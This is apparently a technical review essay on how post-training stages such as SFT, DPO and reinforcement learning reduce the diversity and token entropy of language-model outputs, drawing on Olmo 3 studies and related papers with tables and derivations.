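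This table shows how much each training stage changed the mean embedding distance between answers, averaged over the tasks, in percentage points of the base model's score.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The SFT figure for Instruct covers two rounds of training, because Olmo's developers started Instruct's SFT from the model that had just finished Think's SFT. The second round raised the model's average diversity from 38 to 62 percent of the base model's, and made it more varied on 13 of the 15 tasks. We can't tell from the scores whether some of the lost variety was still in the weights or the new examples taught the model fresh variety.

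Karouzos and colleagues say that Instruct's diversity drops most sharply at DPO. This is true when each stage is compared with the one before it, because Instruct's own SFT mostly restored diversity. Measured from the base model, though, the two rounds of SFT together reduced diversity more than DPO did on nine of the 15 tasks, including stories and general instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' poem test, SFT also reduced Tulu 3 70B's diversity more than twice as much as DPO did.

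DPO reduced Think's diversity much less, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Think having little diversity left to lose. That can't be the whole explanation. DPO removed 37 percent of Instruct's remaining diversity (23 of 62 points), and the same proportion would have been about 14 points for Think, which lost only 4. DPO may have little effect once diversity is low enough, or the two lines' preference data may have had different effects.

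The RL stage raised diversity slightly in Think and lowered it slightly in Instruct, although the developers used the same method for both. So the effect of SFT, DPO or RL on diversity depends on the model that the stage starts from.

### How much the training data matters

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines when a model loses its variety and how sharply. They believe the Think line fell so far at SFT because it learned from only two teachers, whose answers resemble each other. This is plausible, but the lines also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples contain reasoning. Nobody has yet trained two versions that differ only in the number of teachers, which Karouzos and colleagues leave to future work. The final scores are also close, at 38 and 34 percent, so the data seems to have affected when and how sharply variety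 fell more than how much remained at the end.

Changing the training objective can also affect diversity. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) studied nine models, three of which had only been pretrained, and reports that variety narrows after SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to the model overfitting to common patterns in the example answers while neglecting rare ones, and to it forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining.

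These two failures would spread differently. A model that fails to learn rare patterns in example answers will give more uniform answers, but may still continue a web page much as before. Forgetting should also affect how a model continues web pages. Klypa and Cherednichenko test variety with tasks such as continuing stories and responding to open-ended prompts, so their benchmarks don't measure how uncertain the model is about text that people wrote.

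Their remedy keeps the examples and replaces the standard SFT objective with

$$L = -\,g(p,\gamma)\,\beta \log p^{(\beta)}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token in the example, and $p^{(\beta)}$ is that probability after sharpening the distribution with a temperature $\beta$ below 1. The weight $g$, whose shape depends on a setting $\gamma$, puts more emphasis on tokens the model predicts poorly. With $\beta = 0.5$, a 90 to 10 split between two tokens counts as about 99 to 1, so the model has less reason to become any more certain. Klypa and Cherednichenko report more varied output at similar quality. If the same examples can leave a model more or less varied depending on the objective, the data alone doesn't determine the loss.

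### Reinforcement learning without SFT

The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm by itself, because most of them also learned little. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they answered 50 to 61 percent correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as we would expect if the training had hardly changed the models.

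The average also includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, the RL-Zero model with the general reward kept only 49 percent of the base model's diversity, about the same as Think's 46 percent. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the general-reward model's answers to the base model's 77 percent of the time, the highest rate for any RL-Zero model. But a model can also lose variety without giving better answers. The model rewarded for following instructions kept only 55 percent of the base model's diversity on the same task, and its answers won just 33 percent of the comparisons.

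Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the type of reward predicts the loss, because the instruction-following model kept 99 percent of the base model's diversity on average and the code model kept 88 percent. But the gap shrinks to about 5 points without one task, predicting what a program will output, on which the instruction-following model was about twice as varied as the base model. A second code model, trained for more steps, also kept more diversity than the first on all the summarising, instruction, story and value tasks. The ranking of reward types is therefore much less certain than the contrast between RL-Zero and the other two lines.

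### Losses on different tasks

Both Think and Instruct lost diversity on all 15 tasks, but by very different amounts. These six show the range.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Think: kept | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Instruct: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | 20% | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18% |
| Questions about values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
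| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30% | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |
| Predicting program output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | 38% | −9 | −63 | −3 | 26% |
| Geometry (MATH) | −46 | +3 | +4 | 62% | −9 | −42 | +2 | 51% |

Some of the largest losses of variety are on value questions and news summaries, which have many acceptable answers. Part of the loss in mathematics comes from removing wrong answers, but that can't explain why a model's replies to a contested question become so similar.

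The models also lost variety on material they had not seen in post-training. Karouzos and colleagues searched the SFT and DPO data for runs of 13 tokens that also appear in the tasks. For nine of the 15 tasks, including the news summaries, stories and value questions, these runs covered at most 2 percent of the text, yet the losses followed the same pattern as on the other tasks. The loss therefore spreads well beyond the subjects covered in post-training. But every task asks for an answer, so these results are little evidence of whether the loss also spreads beyond the assistant role.

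*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entropy of responses fell continuously during RLHF at ByteDance. Entropy was noticeably higher for creative writing and role-play than for mathematics, coding and logical reasoning, even though the model was answering users' requests in all of these tasks.

They then changed the training prompts. They kept only the 10% of a large new collection on which the model's answers had the lowest reward scores, and they began the training with programming and mathematics. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this gave higher entropy in creative writing and role-play but lower entropy in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. They made both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, the results show that training in a single role can raise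 entropy on some tasks and lower it on others, relative to ordinary RLHF.

Creative writing can have higher entropy than other tasks and still have lost as much diversity. In Karouzos and colleagues' results, Think's stories are far more varied than its GSM8K answers, with diversity scores of 0.20 and 0.05, but both scores are roughly two thirds lower than the base model's. Shen and colleagues compare entropy levels during RLHF without including a base model, so their figures can't show which kind of task lost the most diversity over the whole of post-training.

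### Answering without written reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning and Instruct doesn't, which might explain some of the difference between them. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block in Think's replies, so that the model went straight to its answer. If the reasoning had been making the answers more alike, removing it should have made them more varied.

They report that diversity did not recover on any task at any stage, while accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by about 30 on geometry. They conclude from this that the collapse is in the model's weights, and add that changes at inference time (when the model is in use) can't repair it on their own.

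Most of their scores agree with this, except those for the summaries. The last column here shows recovery, defined earlier as the share of the gap to the base model that a change closes.

| Task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 84% |
| Summarising news (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 69% |
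| Summarising news (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 21% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 13% |
| Questions about values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 3% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 1% |

The variety recovered in the summaries is probably of little use, because their quality fell. The share that GPT-4.1 mini ranked above a reference summary dropped from 38 to 12.5 percent for Reddit posts and from 98 to 50 percent for CNN/DailyMail. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers, also recovered less. For the Reddit posts it rose from 2.2 to 3.0, closing only 40 percent of the gap to the base model's 4.2. This could happen if the sixteen outputs fell into a few distinct groups, such as proper summaries and one recurring kind of failure. Even so, "no recovery" is too strong a description.

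A larger limitation is that the test doesn't change the model's role. The reasoning block is part of the model's reply, so the model apparently stays in the assistant's turn, where both views predict low diversity. The experiment is good evidence that written reasoning doesn't cause most of the collapse, but it can't help us choose between the two views.

Karouzos and colleagues showed that switching off the reasoning does not remedy the loss of variety. But this was only one change to the prompt, and others might work. In other models, rewording the request or removing the chat template restored some variety.

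### How the base model's score affects the figures

All these percentages depend on the base model's score, and Karouzos and colleagues don't say in the paper how they prompted the base model. If they gave it plain text and the other models a chat template, some of the loss they attribute to training may come from the format. If they gave it the template too, markers it had rarely or never seen could have made its output erratic. In either case, its diversity score might partly reflect outputs that don't attempt the task. But the base model solved more than half of the GSM8K problems, so most of its outputs there must have attempted the task.

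The temperature is a smaller concern. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, and they reran the base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0 to check whether the lower setting had distorted its diversity. Its mean embedding distance was only about 11 percent lower at 0.6, far less than the 62 percent drop at Think's SFT. However, they also changed top-p, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. They set it to 70 percent at temperature 1.0 and 95 percent at 0.6, so the stricter cutoff at 1.0 would have offset some of the effect of the higher temperature.

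They also ran this check only on the base model, although the settings may matter more for a post-trained model. Suppose a post-trained model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.6 these become about 0.975 and 0.025, and a 95 percent cutoff then removes the second word. If the base model gives the same words 0.6 and 0.4, they become about 0.66 and 0.34, and the cutoff keeps both. The settings can therefore remove the remaining variety from a model that strongly favors one word while hardly affecting a model that doesn't, which may exaggerate the loss. But they can't have created it, since Kirk and colleagues and Yun and colleagues both found low diversity in post-trained models at a temperature of 1.

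### Own text and other models' text at each stage

None of the Olmo 3 comparisons so far tests whether the loss extends beyond the assistant's turn. G. and Lindsey come closer with a larger Olmo 3 model (32 billion parameters). They had the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR each read their own answers and those of five other assistant models, in the same three formats as in their Llama experiment.

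For each format $c$, we can write the gap as

$$G(c) = H_{others}(c) - H_{own}(c)$$

where $H_{others}$ is the checkpoint's average entropy on the other models' answers and $H_{own}$ its average entropy on its own. A positive gap means that the model is more certain when it reads its own text.

| Checkpoint | Assistant's turn | User's turn | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About zero | About zero | About zero |
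| After SFT | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| After DPO | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| After RLVR | Positive, wider | Positive, wider | Positive, wider |

After SFT, the model was more certain about its own text than about other models' text only in the assistant's turn. In the other two formats, it was less certain about its own. DPO made it more certain about its own text in all three formats, and RLVR widened the gap, most strongly outside the assistant's turn. According to G. and Lindsey, SFT creates an effect that depends on the role marker, and DPO removes that dependence.

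The claim that the effect is confined to the assistant role fits the model after SFT, but not after DPO or RLVR, and most people use models that have been through all the stages. By then, the model remains certain about its own text even when that text appears in the user's turn or as plain text. The effect still depends on context, because who wrote the text matters, but the role matters less than it did after SFT.

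As with G.'s persona results, the gap between the two entropies doesn't show how high either one is, so we can't use it to measure how much entropy the model has lost. The gap could widen because the model became less certain about other models' answers, even if its entropy on its own answers stayed the same. G. and Lindsey plot both entropies but discuss only the gap. The finding that DPO extends the effect to plain text therefore doesn't show that DPO lowers entropy on plain text in general. The plain text also consists of assistants' answers rather than web pages, as in the Llama experiment.

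The change at DPO could also come from the answers themselves. Each checkpoint reads its own answers, so the "own" text changes from stage to stage, while the other five models' answers stay the same. Those five are finished assistants, and their answers may be more predictable to any reader than those of a model that has only had SFT. DPO might have made Olmo's answers more predictable too, without changing how the model treats text it wrote itself. The SFT checkpoint could test this directly by reading the DPO checkpoint's answers as plain text. If its entropy on them were also low, the change would be at least partly in the answers.

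This objection doesn't affect the comparison between formats after SFT, because all three formats contained the same answers. Moving the checkpoint's own answers from the user's turn to the assistant's turn was enough to change the gap from negative to positive. The evidence that SFT makes the effect depend on the role is therefore stronger than the evidence that DPO removes that dependence.

The two Olmo studies also suggest that a training stage can have little effect on the variety of ordinary answers but still change the model elsewhere. In the Think line, DPO lowered answer diversity by only 4 points. In the larger model, DPO coincided with the spread of the own-text effect beyond the assistant's turn. We can't tell whether both happen in the same model, because the studies used different model sizes and measures, and G. and Lindsey don't say whether their checkpoints belong to the Think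 line or the Instruct line.

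## Whether lower entropy means less variety

Most of the evidence for the context-dependent view comes from measuring token entropy, while most of the evidence for the global-loss view comes from comparing whole answers. A model can score low on one measure and high on the other.

Suppose a model recommends a film in 200 tokens. It picks one of eight films with equal probability, and that choice almost completely determines the rest of the answer. The whole answer has an entropy of about log 8, or 2.08 nats, which averages about 0.01 nats per token. The model has almost no variety by the per-token measure, but someone who asks it eight times will get about five different films on average.

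A second model always recommends the same film, but at 50 of the 200 tokens it chooses between two synonyms with equal probability, so it can word its recommendation in about a quadrillion ways. Its answers have an entropy of 34.7 nats, or 0.17 per token, about seventeen times as much as the first model's.

If every possible answer $Y$ has a single meaning $M$, the entropy of whole answers splits into two parts:

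$$H(Y) = H(M) + H(Y|M)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the meaning, and the second is the uncertainty about the wording once the meaning is fixed. The first model's entropy is all in the first term, and the second model's is all in the second. Adding up token entropies gives only the sum of the two terms, so the low entropy that G. and Lindsey found in the assistant's turn could mean fewer ideas, fewer ways of phrasing them, or both.

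### Wording and meaning in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's answers became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning, on average across their 15 tasks as well as in the stories. The mean embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, which is the effective number of different answers out of sixteen, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The average score for distinct n-grams (EAD) rose from 0.42 to 0.58 in both lines. EAD fell on only five tasks, the same in both lines: one of the news-summary tasks, grade-school mathematics, algebra and two programming tasks.

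The rise in EAD may overstate how much more the wording varies between answers, because some of it could come from post-trained models repeating themselves less within each answer. EAD pools the n-grams from all sixteen answers, so a base model that gets stuck repeating a phrase scores low even if its answers have nothing in common. EAD also doesn't measure token entropy, since a model can be nearly certain of every token and still never use the same phrase twice.

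The classifier that looks for contradictions gives a third result. A score of 1 means that a model's answers neither support nor contradict one another on balance, and a higher score means more contradiction. On PRISM, the questions about values, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers still conflicted slightly more than they agreed, although their embedding distance had fallen by 78 percent. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these conflicts are real differences of opinion or incoherence.

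### Wrong answers and real narrowing

A model that makes fewer mistakes usually becomes less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They computed the mean embedding distance twice, once over all sixteen answers ($D_a$) and once over the correct answers only ($D_c$), on problems with at least two correct answers. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

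$$\frac{D_c^{base}-D_c^{post}}{D_a^{base}-D_a^{post}}$$

If a model's diversity falls by 0.20 across all its answers but by only 0.05 among the correct ones, a quarter of the loss is real narrowing and the rest comes from removing errors.

For Think, they report that 83.4 percent of the loss is real narrowing on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The figure is 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, 38 percent on MBPP (short Python programs) and less than 10 percent on HumanEval, another programming test. But applying the formula to their average scores gives higher shares on IFEval, mathematics and MBPP.

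| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Think, all answers | Think, correct only | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 95% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 71% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 70% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 65% |

The difference may come from how the results were averaged over problems. It matters most for MBPP, where most of the loss comes from removing errors according to the published figure, but from real narrowing according to the table. A separate comparison of the structure of correct programs also shows a substantial loss on MBPP. On a scale where 1 means two programs share no structure, the average distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. On HumanEval, the distance barely changed.

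Each model's correct answers also come from a different mix of problems. On MBPP, 19 percent of the base model's programs were correct, compared with 44 percent of Think's, so Think's score includes problems that the base model rarely solved. The comparison understates the narrowing if harder problems allow more kinds of solution, and overstates it if they allow fewer.

Losing variety can be a practical disadvantage even on tasks with one right answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and keep the most frequent. On algebra problems, Think without its written reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49 percent of the time on the first attempt. A majority vote over sixteen answers added 7 percentage points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were about twice as varied. The vote counts only final answers, so reaching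 the right answer in different ways doesn't help by itself, but it may be a sign that the model's attempts are more independent, which does help.

### Several views in one answer

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) studied how much useful content post-training removes from answers to questions with no single correct answer, such as requests for advice and contested questions. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones, drawing five answers to each.

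Pairs of Chat answers shared more word stems than pairs of base answers. The overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. Lake and colleagues conclude that this apparent loss of variety is "largely explained" by the removal of poor answers and the combination of several answers into one. They don't give a percentage for either.

To test the first, they had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content a Chat answer covered. On the open-ended questions, the base answers that Chat's answer covered least were mostly unhelpful, and Chat covered most of the content in the helpful ones. This is reasonable evidence that little useful material disappeared, but it depends on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness. If GPT-4 gives higher ratings to answers that read like an assistant's, it may underrate an unusual base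 answer that some readers would have liked.

The second explanation is longer answers. On the controversial questions, the average length rose from 37 words to 412. GPT-4 classified each answer as yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while Chat presented both sides far more often and more consistently. In Lake and colleagues' terms, the model moved from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where each answer covers a range of reasonable views.

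A single answer from Chat may contain more variety than one from the base model, even though Chat gives nearly the same answer every time. This affects how we read the Olmo 3 result on value questions, because embedding distance is low both when a model always argues the same side and when it always sets out both sides, though the reader sees both sides only in the second case.

The explanation doesn't extend to every task. A model can put five pieces of advice into one answer, but it can't combine five short stories into one story, or five random numbers into one number. Stories and random numbers are among the clearest cases in the research on general loss of variety, but Lake and colleagues tested neither. The open models they tested also had at most 7 billion parameters, while Springer and colleagues found that larger post-trained models wrote less varied stories.

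In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tried to make the base model write like Chat without training it, by showing it examples of Chat's answers to other questions and a summary of the answer they wanted. On the open-ended questions, the best of five attempts overlapped with Chat's answer by 0.33 on average, close to the 0.34 between two of Chat's own answers. So the base model could already write answers much like Chat's, although the summary supplied the content and taking the best of five made the test easier. This fits the idea that post-training selects from what the base model can already do, but it doesn't show whether the post-trained model can still write the other answers the base model can write.

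### Longer answers and total entropy

Longer answers can also raise the word-overlap scores. If every answer to a question draws its word stems at random from the same 400, two answers with 40 stems each will overlap by about 0.05, and two with 200 stems each will overlap by about 0.33, even though the choice of words is equally random in both cases. But length can't explain all of these results. On the controversial questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged only 98 words but overlapped by 0.45, more than Chat's did.

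Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that earlier work on diversity neglected length. They propose measuring the entropy of the whole answer, which they call Canopy Entropy:

$$CE^* = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\Big] = H(N, Y_{1:N} \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $N$ the length of the answer, $Y_{1:N}$ its tokens and $H_t$ the token entropy at step $t$, counting stopping as one of the options. The two sides are equal because the entropies of successive choices add up to the entropy of the whole sequence. The exponential of $CE^*$ is the effective number of complete answers, just as the branching factor is the effective number of next tokens.

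An answer of 40 tokens at 0.5 nats each has a total entropy of 20 nats, while an answer of 200 tokens at 0.2 nats each has a total of 40 nats. A post-trained model can therefore be more certain at every token and still have more possible answers overall, if its answers are longer.

Cheng and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of three models on mathematics, programming, sentence completion and story writing. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task at a temperature of 1. After post-training, the branching factor was lower in all twelve comparisons, and total entropy was lower in all but two, both in story writing. The entropies per token and average lengths in this table are derived from their published figures.

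| Model | Version | Nats per token | Average length in tokens | Total entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 1.27 | 350 | 445 |
| Qwen3-8B | Post-trained | 0.82 | 550 | 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 2.00 | 660 | 1,320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Post-trained | 1.08 | 440 | 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Base | 2.08 | 330 | 692 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Post-trained | 0.80 | 1,120 | 892 |

Gemma's total entropy rose by 29 percent because its stories became more than three times as long. Qwen's rose by 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. Llama's stories became shorter, and its total entropy fell by almost two thirds.

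The rise for Gemma doesn't mean that its stories differ more in plot or theme. If a model writes twice as much with the same uncertainty per token, its total entropy doubles, even if all the extra entropy comes from choosing between synonyms. Total entropy corrects for one problem with the average per token, but it doesn't separate meaning from wording. The base models' figures are also hard to interpret, because these models often treated the prompt as a short text to continue rather than a request for a story.

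Answer length could also affect the Olmo 3 results. Karouzos and colleagues report that length doesn't explain their findings, because tasks with answers of similar length had very different diversity scores. For example, GSM8K and TruthfulQA answers both average about 140 words but score 0.128 and 0.262. But this comparison is between tasks, averaged over all the models, so a base model and its post-trained version could still score differently partly because one writes more.

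### Turning uncertainty into differences of meaning

Cheng and colleagues also claim that post-trained models make better use of the uncertainty they have left. One piece of evidence is the correlation between an answer's length and its entropy per token, calculated separately for each prompt. In most base models, longer answers had less entropy per token. Post-training raised the correlation in eleven of twelve comparisons. For Qwen on programming, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61. They take this to mean that longer answers stay informative instead of becoming redundant. Another possible reason is that base models sometimes repeat themselves in a loop, which makes an answer both long and predictable.

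The main evidence is a regression that uses a model's entropy per token to predict how much its answers differ in meaning, measured by the mean embedding distance among them. It controls for length, task, prompt and model family, and it puts diversity on the logit scale, which stretches scores between 0 and 1 over the whole number line. When entropy rose by one standard deviation, predicted diversity rose by 0.688 on this scale for base models and by 2.011, nearly three times as much, for post-trained ones.

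But the regression also gives post-trained models a lower starting point, by 0.325. If we leave the length terms aside, the predicted gap between a post-trained and a base model at the same entropy is

$$-0.325 + 1.323R$$

where $R$ is the entropy per token in standard deviations above the average. The post-trained model comes out ahead only when $R$ is above about 0.25. Post-training lowered entropy per token in every comparison, so most post-trained models are probably below that point. One standard deviation below the average, the gap is −1.65, and if the base model's diversity score were 0.30, the post-trained model's would be only about 0.08. A steeper slope means that variety grows faster as entropy rises, but also that it disappears faster as entropy falls.

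The difference in slopes might also reflect where each group of models falls on a single curve. Suppose variety in meaning rises quickly as entropy increases from near zero, then levels off. Post-trained models, which have low entropy, would be on the steep part and base models on the flat part, so their slopes would differ even if both followed the same curve. Cheng and colleagues found similar results with other regressions and measures of diversity, which makes the association more trustworthy. They call their framework descriptive, not causal.

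Token entropy and variety of meaning are closely related within post-trained models, so low entropy in the assistant's turn is some evidence of fewer ideas. But the film example shows that entropy can be low even when the ideas are just as varied.

### Choosing a topic in advance

G. and Lindsey tested whether post-trained models write about fewer topics as well as having lower token entropy. They wrote eight prompts that left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." The others asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 from a post-trained model and 50 from its base version.

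On all eight prompts, the post-trained model's most common topic made up a larger share of its responses than the base model's did, and its responses covered fewer distinct topics. G. and Lindsey call the spread over topics semantic entropy and conclude that the post-trained model picks a topic before it writes its first token. The samples alone show only that the topic is easy to predict from the prompt. For example, a model that wrote about haggis 60 percent of the time would still be making part of the choice as it wrote.

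Choosing among fewer topics accounts for very little of the fall in token entropy. If a base model chooses its topic evenly from ten foods, the choice has an entropy of 2.3 nats. If the post-trained model chooses one food 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Anyone who asks repeatedly will notice the loss of about 2 nats, but averaged over a 300-token answer it is less than 0.01 nats per token. Post-trained models also lose entropy after the topic is chosen, and nearly all the fall in token entropy must come from that later part of the answer.

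The second experiment connects the two more directly by making the model write about a topic it might not have chosen. G. and Lindsey used a prefill, a few words placed at the start of the model's answer for it to continue. They took these words from the model's own answer to a specific request, such as "Haggis is" from its answer to a request to describe haggis. They put the prefill after either that request or the open request to think of a food, and measured the average entropy from the 6th token to the 300th.

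The paper reports this result inconsistently. One sentence in the main text says the post-trained model has higher entropy after the matching request, but the chart's caption says it has higher entropy after the open request, in all eight domains. The abstract, section heading and discussion agree with the caption, so the sentence is almost certainly a mistake. The intended result is that entropy rises when the prefill conflicts with the topic the model was going to choose.

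The base model showed the opposite pattern, with lower entropy after the open request. G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrows a choice the base model had left open. The base model's result makes it unlikely that the open request simply leads to less predictable text for any model. Because the prefill was the model's own wording in both cases, the comparison also shows that a post-trained model's low entropy depends partly on whether the text so far fits what it would have written for that prompt.

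The topic may not be the only source of the conflict. An answer to "Think of a food" would more naturally begin by announcing a choice than with "Haggis is", so the prefill's form could be surprising as well as its topic. A prefill that began just as abruptly, but with the food the model names most often, would separate the two effects. If entropy stayed high, the cause would be the form of the opening rather than the change of topic.

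## Why entropy falls

The objective that RLHF and DPO share, a reward minus a KL penalty, gives one reason for the fall in entropy. For a single prompt $x$, the distribution over answers that best meets this objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the reference model (usually the SFT model), $r$ the reward, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,KL(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Its first term doesn't depend on the model, and the KL term is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

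Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. With the penalty $\beta$ set to 0.5, the formula multiplies the first probability by $e^2$, about 7.4, and then rescales all three so they sum to 1. Entropy falls from 1.03 to about 0.45 nats. The other rows change which answer is rewarded and the size of the penalty.

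| Rewarded answer | $\beta$ | New probabilities | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.88, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.22, 0.13, 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Third | 1 | 0.37, 0.22, 0.40 | 1.07 |
| First | 0.05 | nearly 1, 0, 0 | nearly 0 |

Rewarding an answer that the reference model seldom gave can raise entropy if the penalty is strong. With a weak enough penalty, rewarding any single answer lowers entropy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents collapse, since every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. This is true even in the last row, but the second answer's probability there is about one in a billion.

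The formula applies to one prompt at a time. During training, the reward and the penalty are both computed on the model's answers to the training prompts, so neither depends on how the model predicts a newspaper article with no prompt. If a model stored its answers in a table with one row per prompt, this training would not change its predictions for the article. A neural network uses the same weights for everything, so its predictions for the article may change too, but we can't work out from the formula by how much. The objective therefore explains why entropy falls in the contexts used for post-training, which fits the context-dependent view. For the global-loss view to hold, there must be a further reason for the loss to spread to other text.

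### Equal rewards, weak penalties and clipping

In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. The formula then multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. If the reference model gave one correct solution a probability of 0.5 and another 0.005, the first is still 100 times as likely as the second at the optimum.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty and equal rewards, the optimal distribution tends to put most of its probability on a single group of high-reward answers. They conclude that the objective itself causes the collapse, whichever algorithm optimizes it. Their remedy rescales the rewards so that the optimal distribution covers all the high-reward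 groups.

In the example with equal rewards, though, the imbalance comes from the reference model. Training to the exact optimum would remove the wrong answers without changing the variety among the right ones. If a model loses variety among correct answers that earn equal rewards, something must have moved it away from this optimum.

Entropy may fall because the network can't represent the optimum exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, among the distributions the network can represent, training with a weak KL penalty then favours one with a slightly higher share of correct answers, however far it is from the base model. A narrow distribution that is right 99 percent of the time would beat a broad one that is right 98 percent of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related argument that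 maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

The training algorithm can also lower entropy. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, use clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move the probability of a sampled token. G. and Lindsey report that Park and colleagues (2025) found that clipping lowers entropy even when the rewards are random. Random rewards don't favor any particular answer, so a preference for certain answers can't explain that result.

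The title of Park and colleagues' paper attributes the fall in entropy to the upper limit and a rise to the lower one. The upper limit plausibly lowers entropy because it is proportional. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, which makes it harder for rare tokens to catch up. This effect doesn't depend on the answer's subject, so it could make a model less varied on many topics at once. But it acts on text that the model samples in training, which is normally in the assistant's turn.

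### How a loss could spread through shared weights

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, describes one way that an update in one context could affect another. In its last step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi$, and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Suppose training rewards token $y$ in context $c_i$. Leaving aside changes to the feature vectors themselves, the scores in another context $c$ change in proportion to

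$$r\,\big(\phi(c)\cdot\phi(c_i)\big)\,\big(e_y - \pi(\cdot|c_i)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward after subtracting the penalty, $e_y$ is a vector with a 1 for token $y$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi(\cdot|c_i)$ is the list of next-token probabilities in $c_i$. If the two feature vectors point in similar directions, the token that earned the reward gets the largest increase in $c$ as well, whatever $c$ is about.

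Tomihari found that the feature vectors of different samples tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The model sampled the rewarded tokens itself, so most were tokens it already favoured. Tomihari therefore expects the updates that reward them to make the model more confident in general. This is the clearest mechanism supporting the global-loss view.

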